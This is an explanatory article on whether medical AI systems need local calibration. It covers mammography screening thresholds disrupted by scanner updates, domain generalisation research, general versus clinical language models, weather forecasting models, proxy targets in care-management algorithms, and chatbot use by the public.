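Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. Most of the mammograms were from 2015 and 2016, so they could count cancers that appeared in the following 39 months. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). Both detection rates look poor because the count includes cancers found only between screenings or at the next one.

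Google had set a separate threshold for each service from that service's earlier records, which was already a form of domain-specific calibration, though it left the model's weights unchanged. This took 10,000 cases at each of the two centres that Warren and colleagues studied, and Google advised doing the same before any NHS centre used the system.

Kelly and colleagues then began a silent trial in November 2023 at 12 sites belonging to two London services. The system read the mammograms of 9,266 women, but the staff never saw its output. The team set the first thresholds from the older data and reviewed them after about two weeks.

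| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| System, reset threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the system to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After the reset, the system was exactly at that limit in service 1, partly because the human readers there had begun recalling more women. In service 2, it still recalled over five percentage points more women than the first reader.

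The AUROC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98 in both the old data and the live trial, so the system still ranked cancers above other cases equally well, even though the threshold failed. But the live figure rests on only 73 cancers, all found through ordinary screening. If only the system had flagged a cancer, nobody would have recalled the woman on that basis, and the analysis would probably have counted the flag as a false alarm. The 0.98 therefore shows that the system still gave high scores to cancers that human readers could find.

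### New scanners and stricter readers

The older data had already shown a higher recall rate with a newer scanner. Hologic made most of the mammography scanners in the study. At the thresholds Google had chosen, the system recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women whose images came from Hologic's older Lorad Selenia scanner, but 10.9% of the 4,692 whose images came from the newer Selenia Dimensions. The rate for the newer scanner was close to the 11.3% and 12.3% in the live trial. Kelly and colleagues say the arrival of the newer scanner was one cause of the higher recall rates, but they don't estimate how much of the increase it explains.

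They also found that human readers had become more specific, especially at service 2. National policy may have contributed. According to the *Meeting Abstracts*, the NHS programme lowered its target recall rates in April 2021. At a screening unit in Gateshead, in north-east England, the share of women recalled after their first screening fell from 7.1% in 2018–19 to 4.6% in 2021–22. The unit also began arbitrating more cases around the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the new targets.

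A change like this can make a threshold out of date even if the women, the scanners and the scores stay the same. A system that recalled about as many women as readers did in 2016 would look oversensitive compared with the stricter readers of 2023.

### A software update in Aberdeen

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest evidence that equipment alone can make a threshold unsuitable, in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*. They tested Mia, a system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on past mammograms from 55,916 women in the Aberdeen region of Scotland. All five of the region's scanners were Selenia Dimensions machines. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several other scanners, including the older Lorad Selenia, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

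Mia's AUROC was 0.95, but at its preset threshold it flagged 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. With Mia as the second reader, more than 40 of every 100 women would have gone to arbitration. On the earlier assumption, those arbitrations would have taken as long as 200 ordinary reads, and using Mia would have saved only 100 reads.

Kheiron set a new threshold using 16,204 local mammogram examinations supplied by the researchers, including those of 200 women with cancer. Monthly results showed that the share of women Mia flagged jumped on four scanners, at a different date on each. Each date matched an update to that scanner's software. Before the update, Mia flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women a month, and afterwards between 23.8% and 38.6%. The first human reader's monthly rate showed no such jump.

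The four scanners received the update at different times, so a change in the women screened or the season is an unlikely explanation. The update did not change the scanners' make or model, so a hospital that listed its equipment by model would have seen no reason to retest Mia.

Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version. Among 45,444 women whose records it hadn't used to set the thresholds, the share Mia flagged fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. Mia caught 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, down from 298, though the first human reader had caught only 261. The new thresholds therefore flagged about 16,000 fewer women and missed 21 more cancers, or one more for every 760 or so fewer flags. A second human reader would probably have caught many of the 21, but the trade-off is large enough that a screening service should decide on it openly.

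### One threshold for three scanners

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, examined a Swiss programme that used scanners from three manufacturers. They ran 22,673 past mammograms through iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores each one from 0 to 100. They compared the best single threshold for the whole programme, 23, with the best threshold for each scanner.

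| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged at 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Screening cancers flagged at 23 | 60 of 62 | 21 of 33 | 18 of 20 |
| Scanner's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Women flagged at own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Screening cancers flagged at own threshold | 58 of 62 | 25 of 33 | 18 of 20 |

Separate thresholds reduced the overall share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of screening cancers flagged from 99 to 101. The true benefit is probably smaller, because Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to test the thresholds on cases other than those used to set them.

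On the Philips scanner, the system still missed eight of the 33 cancers that screening had found, even with a threshold set for that scanner. Cancers on Philips images had a median score of 28, compared with 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE. Lowering the threshold further would catch more cancers but also flag many more healthy women. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners, which may explain the low scores. Blum and colleagues suggest that a programme may have to stop using a system on a scanner like this.

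The system's licence covered all three scanners, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed so much between them. Anyone who read the scores directly could easily have misjudged a case, because a score of 20 is above the best threshold for the Philips scanner but well below the one for the Siemens scanner.

Google's system might have a similar weakness. Siemens scanners make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme but supplied only 0.9% of the system's training images. Warren and colleagues found that replacing the second reader with the system lowered sensitivity by 5.7 percentage points on Siemens images. But that result comes from only 35 women with cancer, and Kelly and colleagues found broadly consistent performance across manufacturers in their larger set of mammograms.

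### An Aberdeen trial that could not recalibrate

In 2023 the Aberdeen service used a later version of Mia on current patients, in an evaluation called GEMINI (unrelated to Google's models). *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before the evaluation began. Time and governance constraints ruled that out, so the team used thresholds based on the service's older mammograms.

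These thresholds had held up better than the ones in London. At the setting used with patients, Mia recommended recalling 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The increase may be due to a further update to the scanners' software or to natural variation. The service also paused all changes to its scanners during the evaluation because of what had happened before, but a routine screening programme could hardly do that for years.

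Every woman had ordinary double reading. If the readers decided not to recall a woman but Mia flagged her, two or three senior readers looked at her images again. They reviewed 1,345 women and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. Ordinary reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check raised the number found by 10.4%.

The main workflow also had a part that was only simulated, in which Mia replaced the second reader whenever Mia and the first reader agreed that a woman didn't need recalling. This lost none of the 106 cancers, and the whole workflow needed 19% to 31% fewer human reads, depending on how many people took part in each extra review. The service found the extra cancers in practice but only modelled the saving in work. First readers might behave differently if they knew that no second person would check many of their decisions.

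Mia had a different threshold for each of its two tasks. The team also simulated a stricter threshold for the extra check, which would have sent 896 women to the senior readers instead of 1,345 and found 10 of the 11 cancers. A service short of senior readers might well prefer the stricter threshold.

The biggest failure in the evaluation came from the service's IT system, not from thresholds. An old coding error logged a session out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, never reached Mia. Mia's own rules excluded the images of another 1,260 women. The final analysis covered 10,889 of the 17,421 women who attended. The 11 extra cancers found with Mia amount to 1.0 per 1,000 women analysed, but 0.6 per 1,000 who attended.

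The women affected by the fault had almost the same recall and cancer rates as the others, so it probably didn't distort the comparison between Mia and the readers. The fault would have mattered a good deal in routine use. No test on a collected dataset could have revealed it, because such a test uses only images that have already reached the system.

### What arbitrators do with extra flags

The people who review the flags also affect whether a sensitive threshold finds more cancers. Kelly and colleagues simulated Google's system as the second reader and found that the two readers together would flag 18% to 20% more cancers before arbitration. A simulation can't reproduce arbitration, so Warren and colleagues asked 22 readers to arbitrate 8,732 past cases from two London centres, using the same system and thresholds.

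Most of the gain disappeared after arbitration. Screening with the system found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 for two human readers, a difference that could easily be chance. Before arbitration, the first reader and the system together had flagged about a third of the cancers that later appeared between screenings or at the next one. Arbitrators dismissed most of these flags, leaving between 8% and 9% of those cancers flagged. Some dismissals were understandable, because the system had marked the wrong place in 36 of 84 wrongly dismissed cases where the team knew the cancer's position.

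The effect on workload depended on each centre's arbitration rules. The first centre arbitrated only disagreements, and its arbitrations rose by 142%, from 3.9% of women to 9.4%. The second already arbitrated every recall, and its arbitrations rose by 22%, from 11.3% to 13.8%. Total reading time still fell, by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Warren and colleagues advise developers to consider a centre's arbitration rules when setting the threshold for that centre.

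In GEMINI, by contrast, the extra flags led directly to more diagnoses. This may be partly because its senior readers had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### A cheap change that takes months to check

A threshold is a single number, and changing it takes far less data than retraining. Google trained its system on images from 76,142 women, whereas setting a threshold took 10,000 cases per centre. But a centre may not have enough recent cases. Screening in the Aberdeen region found about 150 cancers a year among eligible women, so collecting the 200 that Kheiron used would take around 16 months. A scanner update in that time could make the older cases misleading. After the researchers discovered the update during the 2023 study, they had to give Kheiron 35 more cancer cases to set the second threshold.

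The London team avoided the wait for outcomes by adjusting the threshold based on the recall rate, which it knew within days. Two weeks of data were enough to show that a recall rate of 11% was too high, but without outcomes the team could not tell how many cancers the new threshold would miss.

Smaller changes are much harder to see. The larger London service screened about 700 women a week during the trial, and five or six of them had cancer. With a true recall rate of 10%, the weekly figure would vary between about 8% and 12% by chance alone. If the system began missing an extra one in five cancers, it would miss about one more a week, and this could go unnoticed for months. Kelly and colleagues found that both the system's results and the human readers' varied widely from week to week, and concluded that their trial of about eight weeks was too short to judge stability.

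Someone must also have the authority and the skill to change the threshold. In Aberdeen, the developer recommended a change that the service couldn't make in time. Letting centres set their own thresholds might help, but de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues expect many would lack the data or the expertise, and they suggest national datasets for setting thresholds. Kelly and colleagues want regulators to let developers agree changes in advance. They expect threshold changes to be enough for moderate drift, but think a substantial change in how scanners produce images may require retraining.

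## Can broader training replace local calibration?

Many screening centres lack the cases or the expertise to set their own thresholds, so a system that needed no adjustment would suit them best. A developer could try to build one by training a single model on so many hospitals, scanners and populations that a new site would contain nothing unfamiliar. The pneumonia networks described earlier offer some support. In Indiana, the network trained on two other hospitals did better than those trained on only one, although the difference could be chance. Developers have since trained models on a large part of the public web, which makes the idea harder to dismiss.

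### What a model learns from pooled hospitals

If a developer pools records from many hospitals, the model learns an average. For patients with a particular record *x*:

pooled risk = sum over hospitals of (the hospital's share of all patients with record *x*) × (the risk for *x* at that hospital)

Under a covariate shift, patients with the same record have the same risk everywhere, so the average risk learned from the training hospitals is correct for every hospital, including those that supplied no data. Broad training can then fully replace local calibration, as long as it includes enough patients of every kind.

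Broad training can deal with differences between sites only if the model's inputs reflect them. Under a concept shift, where the same inputs carry different risks at different sites, a model trained on pooled data can be wrong at every site. Suppose two hospitals each supply 500 patients with the same readings, and 30% of them go to intensive care at the first but only 10% at the second, which has a step-down ward. The pooled model predicts 20% for all of them. Adding a hundred more hospitals would change that average without making it right for either hospital. But if the records also showed whether a hospital has a step-down ward, the model could learn both risks and apply the right one at a third hospital.

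### Special methods and ordinary training

Researchers have spent more than a decade on domain generalisation, training on data from several sources, or domains, to predict well in one that supplied no training data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested how much the methods designed for this helped. They used seven image datasets, most with domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or different wildlife cameras. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others, and measured accuracy in the hidden one.

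Ordinary training minimises errors over all the pooled cases. Each of the eight special methods added something, such as extra weight for the domains with the most errors, or a penalty when a network's internal features had different averages in different domains. Across 45,900 training runs, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in the hidden domains, and the best special method averaged 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried two other ways of choosing each method's settings, and no special method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

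One of those ways used labelled images from the hidden domain to choose among 20 versions of each model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a fair benchmark, but it resembles what a hospital with some local outcomes could do. It made a large difference on a set of coloured digits in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2% for a method that looks for relations that hold in every domain, and from 52.0% to 58.5% for ordinary training. On those digits, the first method therefore beat ordinary training only when local labels were used to choose the version. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest approach for someone who really wanted to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them.

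Because cartoons and coloured digits are so unlike hospital data, among other reasons, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with differences that arise in practice, including tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different regions and years. Models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the shifted data in all ten, and existing methods for handling such shifts didn't close the gap. A model that identified land use from satellite images was correct 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. The training images included both continents, so including a region in the training data did not guarantee good accuracy there.

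WILDS can't show how often a change of setting lowers accuracy, because Koh and colleagues chose only datasets where accuracy fell. They also list several shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as a change of location when recognising objects from a car and a change of users when judging the tone of Yelp reviews. A new setting may or may not make a model worse, so a deployer can't assume either.

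### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy away

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on unfamiliar data. The correlation held across several real shifts in data, including in satellite images and wildlife photographs, and across different model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. A buyer who can't test competing systems locally might therefore do reasonably well by choosing the one with the best ordinary test score.

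However, accuracy can fall sharply in a new setting even when it correlates strongly with accuracy in the original one. If three models scored 80%, 85% and 90% in the original setting and 50%, 60% and 70% in the new one, the correlation would be perfect, but the best model would still have lost 20 points. The correlation also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether probabilities or thresholds will remain reliable. Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation for one of the few medical examples, the tissue slides from different hospitals.

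Miller and colleagues found this pattern among models of very different quality. Among the 50 image classifiers described earlier, accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted accuracy on pixelated ones, probably because the classifiers differed only in their random seed and had almost identical ordinary scores. An ordinary test score can probably separate a good model from a poor one, but it helps little in choosing between two good ones.

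### Images from the whole web

CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web, recognised objects in sketches and paintings far better than earlier networks, so it seemed to have made much of this research unnecessary. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tests why it did better by comparing a version of CLIP trained only on natural photographs with one trained on an equal number of ordinary web images, an estimated 8% to 14% of which were drawings, paintings and other renditions. The version trained only on photographs performed significantly and consistently worse on renditions, whatever the size of the training set.

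The result partly supports broad training, since including the new kind of image helped. But it also suggests that much of the network's success depended on having been trained on such images. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that methods newer than those of 2020 perform best on the same datasets, but describes generalisation to truly new domains as an open problem. The practical difficulty for a hospital is finding out whether a model's training data included anything like its own patients, scanners and records, because the developer may not publish that information.

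More varied training can also reduce accuracy. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, using mixtures of ordinary examples and examples with misleading features. The more misleading examples the mixture contained, the better both models did on kinds of misleading features absent from the fine-tuning data. But both became worse on ordinary images. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common misleading cases are in the particular setting where the model will be used.

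Some methods adapt a broadly trained model using unlabelled data from the new setting, which is easier to collect than local outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested such methods when misleading features were common and new data was scarce. Most did poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. They make the new data resemble the old, but may match the backgrounds of photographs instead of the objects. The paper's own method did much better, improving on ordinary training by 6.6% to 49.5% on three datasets. However, these datasets are benchmarks for exactly this problem, and every method needs an assumption about how the unseen outcomes relate to the records.

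It is also difficult to check that a model has stopped relying on a shortcut, because the test needs cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and these are usually rare. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), validation scores for corrected models significantly overestimated the models' performance on new test data. If a validation set has only two cases where the shortcut fails, a developer who tries enough versions of a model will eventually find one that gets both right by luck.

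### General language models against medical products

Language models are the strongest candidates for replacing local calibration with broad training, since they learn from text on almost every subject. In 2023, hospitals still had a good reason to train their own models. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that fairly small models trained on clinical notes substantially outperformed much larger general models prompted with only instructions and a few examples.

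Since then, general models have improved enough to overtake many specialised ones. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that medical training improved two small models by about 17% and 20% over the general models they started from. But the best average score went to Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical adaptation. *Medmarks* (2026) also found that medical training helped on most of its datasets. A newer general model narrowly beat one of the medical models on one set of tests (0.559 to 0.552) but lost to it on open-ended questions (0.413 to 0.476). Medical training still seems to improve a given model, but a buyer may gain more by switching to a better general one.

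In a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared finished products, testing three general models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which are sold to clinicians. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 500 items from HealthBench, a benchmark that measures agreement with expert clinicians.

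| | Exam questions correct | HealthBench score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On the exam, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Gemini led by 39, but the general models' training data may have included some of the questions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that peer reviewers raised this problem, and that a panel of three AI models graded answers. The researchers therefore added 100 real questions from physicians, and 12 clinicians judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models did better again, and the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary in Google Search.

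OpenEvidence objected to the methods and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. The lead researcher stood by the study and said the team had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

### An opposite result within weeks

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked 149 American physicians to compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again without naming the systems. The 620 main questions came from a week of real use of OpenEvidence. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer more often than its rival's, by a margin of 24.7 percentage points. The margin was −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

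The company collected the data under a plan agreed with the researchers, and it paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still led, but by less, when Feng and colleagues looked only at physicians without an OpenEvidence account.

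The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the *Nature Medicine* team took its real questions from an organisation's ChatGPT service. The general models won on those questions, while OpenEvidence won on questions from its own users. Doctors may well ask the two kinds of tool different questions, in which case each study favoured the kind whose users supplied the questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led on accuracy by 14.1 points on 187 HealthBench questions in the later study. The two studies also used different graders, scoring methods and model versions.

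Together, the two studies show that neither models labelled as medical nor general models reliably give better answers. They provide much less evidence about local calibration, because OpenEvidence is a product for medicine in general and its makers haven't fitted it to the patients, drug stocks or referral rules of any one hospital. Neither study measured how the answers affected patients' care, which would take a trial with clinicians and patients. The *Nature Medicine* researchers suggest that hospitals build models on their own data and use general ones alongside them for less sensitive work.

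### Answers that are wrong for the place or the patient

*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) defines a contextual error as an answer that looks appropriate from the medical record but is wrong because some of the context is missing or misunderstood. It describes three kinds of case. In the first, a patient with a rare disease has both neurological and lung symptoms, and each specialist considers only the common diseases of one organ. In the second, a risk score ignores differences in disease rates between regions. In the third, an emergency patient who has missed a cancer referral gets a reminder to book an appointment, when the real obstacle may be distance, childcare or getting time off work.

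Their tuberculosis example shows why medical knowledge alone may not prevent such errors. The World Health Organization recommends a preventive drug, isoniazid, for people with HIV in places where tuberculosis is common, even if they show no sign of active disease. A language model could reproduce that guideline perfectly and still give the wrong advice if its input omits where the patient lives. The best time to start the drug is also in dispute, partly because of regional differences in risk and concerns about drug resistance.

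Li and colleagues argue from illustrative cases and don't estimate how often contextual errors happen or how much harm they do. They would prefer models that adjust to the specialty, place and patient while answering, rather than models refitted for every hospital. Fine-tuning needs curated data, can make a model worse at other tasks, and raises privacy concerns when hospitals want to share the resulting model.

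For the pooled hospitals, this means adding the step-down ward to the record. A hospital could then avoid changing the model's weights, but somebody must still supply the local facts and keep them up to date. The model must also have learned how those facts alter the answer. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* found that most models struggled with a Chinese-language benchmark, probably because they had learned mainly from English text, while models with a stronger multilingual basis did better. Stating in a prompt that the patient is in a Chinese hospital won't help much if the training text contained little about Chinese hospitals.

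### Confidence that is right only on average

A model's confidence can be accurate overall but inaccurate in every field it covers. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) gives the accuracy of several fake-news detectors by subject. One was right 88.65% of the time overall, but 97.37% of the time on military stories and 75.00% on science. If it had attached a confidence of 89% to every answer, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated across the whole test set. But it would have been overconfident by 14 percentage points on science stories and underconfident by about eight on military ones. An organisation that used it only to check science stories would need a different correction from one that used it only for military stories.

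Language models carry the same risk in medicine, although direct evidence is limited. Feng and colleagues asked three general models to judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians, and the models' stated preferences were more extreme. GPT-5.5 also noticeably favoured its own answers. The models mostly agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but disagreed with them on how the others ranked. The study tested models as judges, so it doesn't show how a chatbot's stated confidence changes between specialties such as cardiology and dermatology.

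Broad training has not made predicted probabilities accurate elsewhere in medicine. The general-purpose system in *MedJev* saved the hospital from having to build a model, but its probabilities needed a correction based on 50 labelled local cases before they were of much use.

### One model for the world's weather

Weather forecasting is probably the best case for a single model that works everywhere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a machine-learned model called the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which covers the whole globe. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), such models have begun to rival or outperform forecasts computed from the laws of physics.

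ECMWF ran the AIFS as an experimental model for some months while refining it with its member states and users, according to a press release reposted by GeoGarage (2025). The model became fully operational in February 2025. A second version produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF tested it separately on real-time forecasts before making it operational on 1 July 2025. ECMWF runs this version alongside the physics-based system, and its director of forecasts describes the two approaches as complementary (ECMWF, 2025).

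The training data cover an unusually large share of what the model will encounter. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the 51-forecast version was trained on 38 years of reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather, and eight years of the centre's operational analyses. An analysis is the best estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given moment, and the model starts every forecast from one. Training on the operational analyses is therefore a form of calibration to the setting, because they are the kind of data the model receives in use.

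The training also rewards accurate uncertainty. It uses the continuous ranked probability score, which in its simplest form compares two forecasts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with the observed value *y*:

score = (|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) / 2 − |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / 2

Lower scores are better. If the temperature is 10 °C and both forecasts were 13 °C, the score is 3. If the forecasts were 9 °C and 13 °C, the score is 0, even though they were off by 2 degrees on average. Over many cases, forecasts whose spread matches the real uncertainty get the best average score, so the model learns to avoid being both confident and wrong.

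Data alone did not solve every problem. The 2025 update added physical constraints to the model, which substantially improved its rainfall forecasts. ECMWF slides describe the system as limited by the quality of its training data and mention a continuing search for strange behaviour.

Forecasts of extreme weather are harder to judge than forecasts of ordinary weather, and ECMWF's *ML for forecasters* treats them separately from overall skill. The training data run from 1979 to 2023, so an event that hits a given town once in ten years will appear only four or five times in the data for that town. A global model can learn from similar storms elsewhere, but good average scores are still little evidence of how well it forecasts the worst ones.

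A global forecast may also need a local correction. The 51-forecast version started with a grid of about 25 km, so a valley and the hill above it could share one value. Air typically cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so a weather station 400 metres above the average height of its grid square would be about 2.6 °C colder than forecast. Anyone with a thermometer there could correct most of this by subtracting the average error. If daily errors were roughly independent, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, 60 days of readings would give the correction to within about half a degree, 19 times out of 20. The clinic discussed earlier, with a 10% outcome rate, needed 860 patients for a much rougher adjustment.

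### Why a hospital is harder than the atmosphere

A single model is most likely to work without local calibration when nature determines the outcome. The air over Aberdeen obeys the same physics as the air over Zurich, so data from one place are useful in the other. The model is much less likely to work when the outcome partly records human decisions, such as an admission, a diagnosis code or a missed payment. Whether a patient is recorded as having sepsis, for example, partly depends on which tests doctors order and how the hospital defines the condition, and those can differ between neighbouring towns.

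A weather model also receives the relevant local facts every time it runs, because each forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere. The breast screening system in Aberdeen received images but no information that a software update had changed how the scanners produced them. Training on images from both software versions might have prevented the jump in the number of women flagged. It would have protected less against the next update, because images from that version didn't exist yet.

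ECMWF has an advantage there too, because it controls both the model and the system that supplies its starting data. On 12 May 2026, it upgraded the physics-based system and introduced new versions of its AI models. A hospital usually buys its scanner, record system and prediction model from different companies, and any of them can change its product without consulting the others.

Even with these advantages, ECMWF tested its model on live forecasts before relying on it. This was easy to do because forecasts for everywhere in the world can be checked against the actual weather within 15 days. The London screening study had to wait 39 months to count the cancers that both readers and software had missed. When a doctor takes advice from a general language model, the advice may never be checked against the outcome unless the hospital sets up a way to record outcomes.

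## When is calibration not enough?

A hospital's patients may be no better off even after it corrects a system's probabilities, chooses a threshold from its own outcomes and confirms both on new cases. Those steps make the predictions match the recorded outcomes, but they don't show whether the outcome was the right one to predict, whether the system will receive usable data, or what people will do with its predictions. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome.

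### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used product that scored patients by their predicted health care costs. It predicted costs well and, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, equally well for Black and White patients.

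But Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill White patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment in the programme became automatic, they had 26% more chronic illnesses, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

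Suppose two patients have the same five chronic conditions. One sees several specialists and costs $10,000 a year, while the other can't easily reach a clinic and costs $6,000. A perfect cost model predicts both figures and ranks the first patient higher. Recalibrating it on local costs wouldn't help, because the predictions are already correct.

Cost was a proxy here, a measurable stand-in for what the people running the programme cared about. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe other proxies that are harder to replace. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show only who was arrested. A screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is meant to find children at risk of maltreatment, but it predicts foster placements and repeat calls to the authorities because nobody has a complete record of which children were mistreated.

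Health records contain better measures of illness than cost. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, but they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The size of the gap may well differ elsewhere. A hospital may not need much data to look for a similar problem, since *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for comparing possible targets with data from only 1,024 patients.

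Illness is also an imperfect target. The programme is based on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. But a dying patient might score highest for illness and gain less from a care manager than someone with badly controlled diabetes. An insurer setting next year's budget, by contrast, does want to predict cost. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that developers work through questions about the prediction task and the data when deciding whether to build a tool.

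### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Previously, a nurse assessed each photograph of the retina and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Nurses varied in how well they could judge the photographs. The system could give an answer while the patient was still there.

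The system rejected photographs below a certain quality, about a fifth of the total in the first six months. Most of the clinics had no room they could darken, and pupils stay small in bright light, which makes for poor photographs. Slow internet connections also delayed the screening, because the clinics had to upload each image. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, often on another day.

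Refusing to grade a poor photograph is sensible, since a guess could be worse, but accuracy on graded photographs can then differ a good deal from the share of disease that a programme finds. Suppose the system catches 90% of the patients with disease whose photographs it accepts, but rejects the photographs of 21% of patients with disease, and half of those patients go to the specialist. Even if the specialist misses nobody, the programme finds 0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.50, or about 82%, of patients with disease. In a bright clinic, darkening the room so that fewer photographs are rejected might help more than changing the system's threshold.

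*From Proof of Concept to Production*, a commentary on the study, concluded that the technology wasn't yet working well in production. In 2022 Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported much better results from more than 7,600 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The system caught about 91% of sight-threatening disease, compared with about 85% for retina specialists, with nearly the same specificity. This is good evidence that the system could read photographs from ordinary Thai clinics. It doesn't show how much the lighting and connections had improved, because the two studies measured different things.

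### What people told the chatbot

A system can also get all the data it needs in a test but not in use, because the user decides what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. They asked them what might be wrong and which of five actions to take, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

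The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

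People in the control group did about as well at choosing an action as people using a model, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

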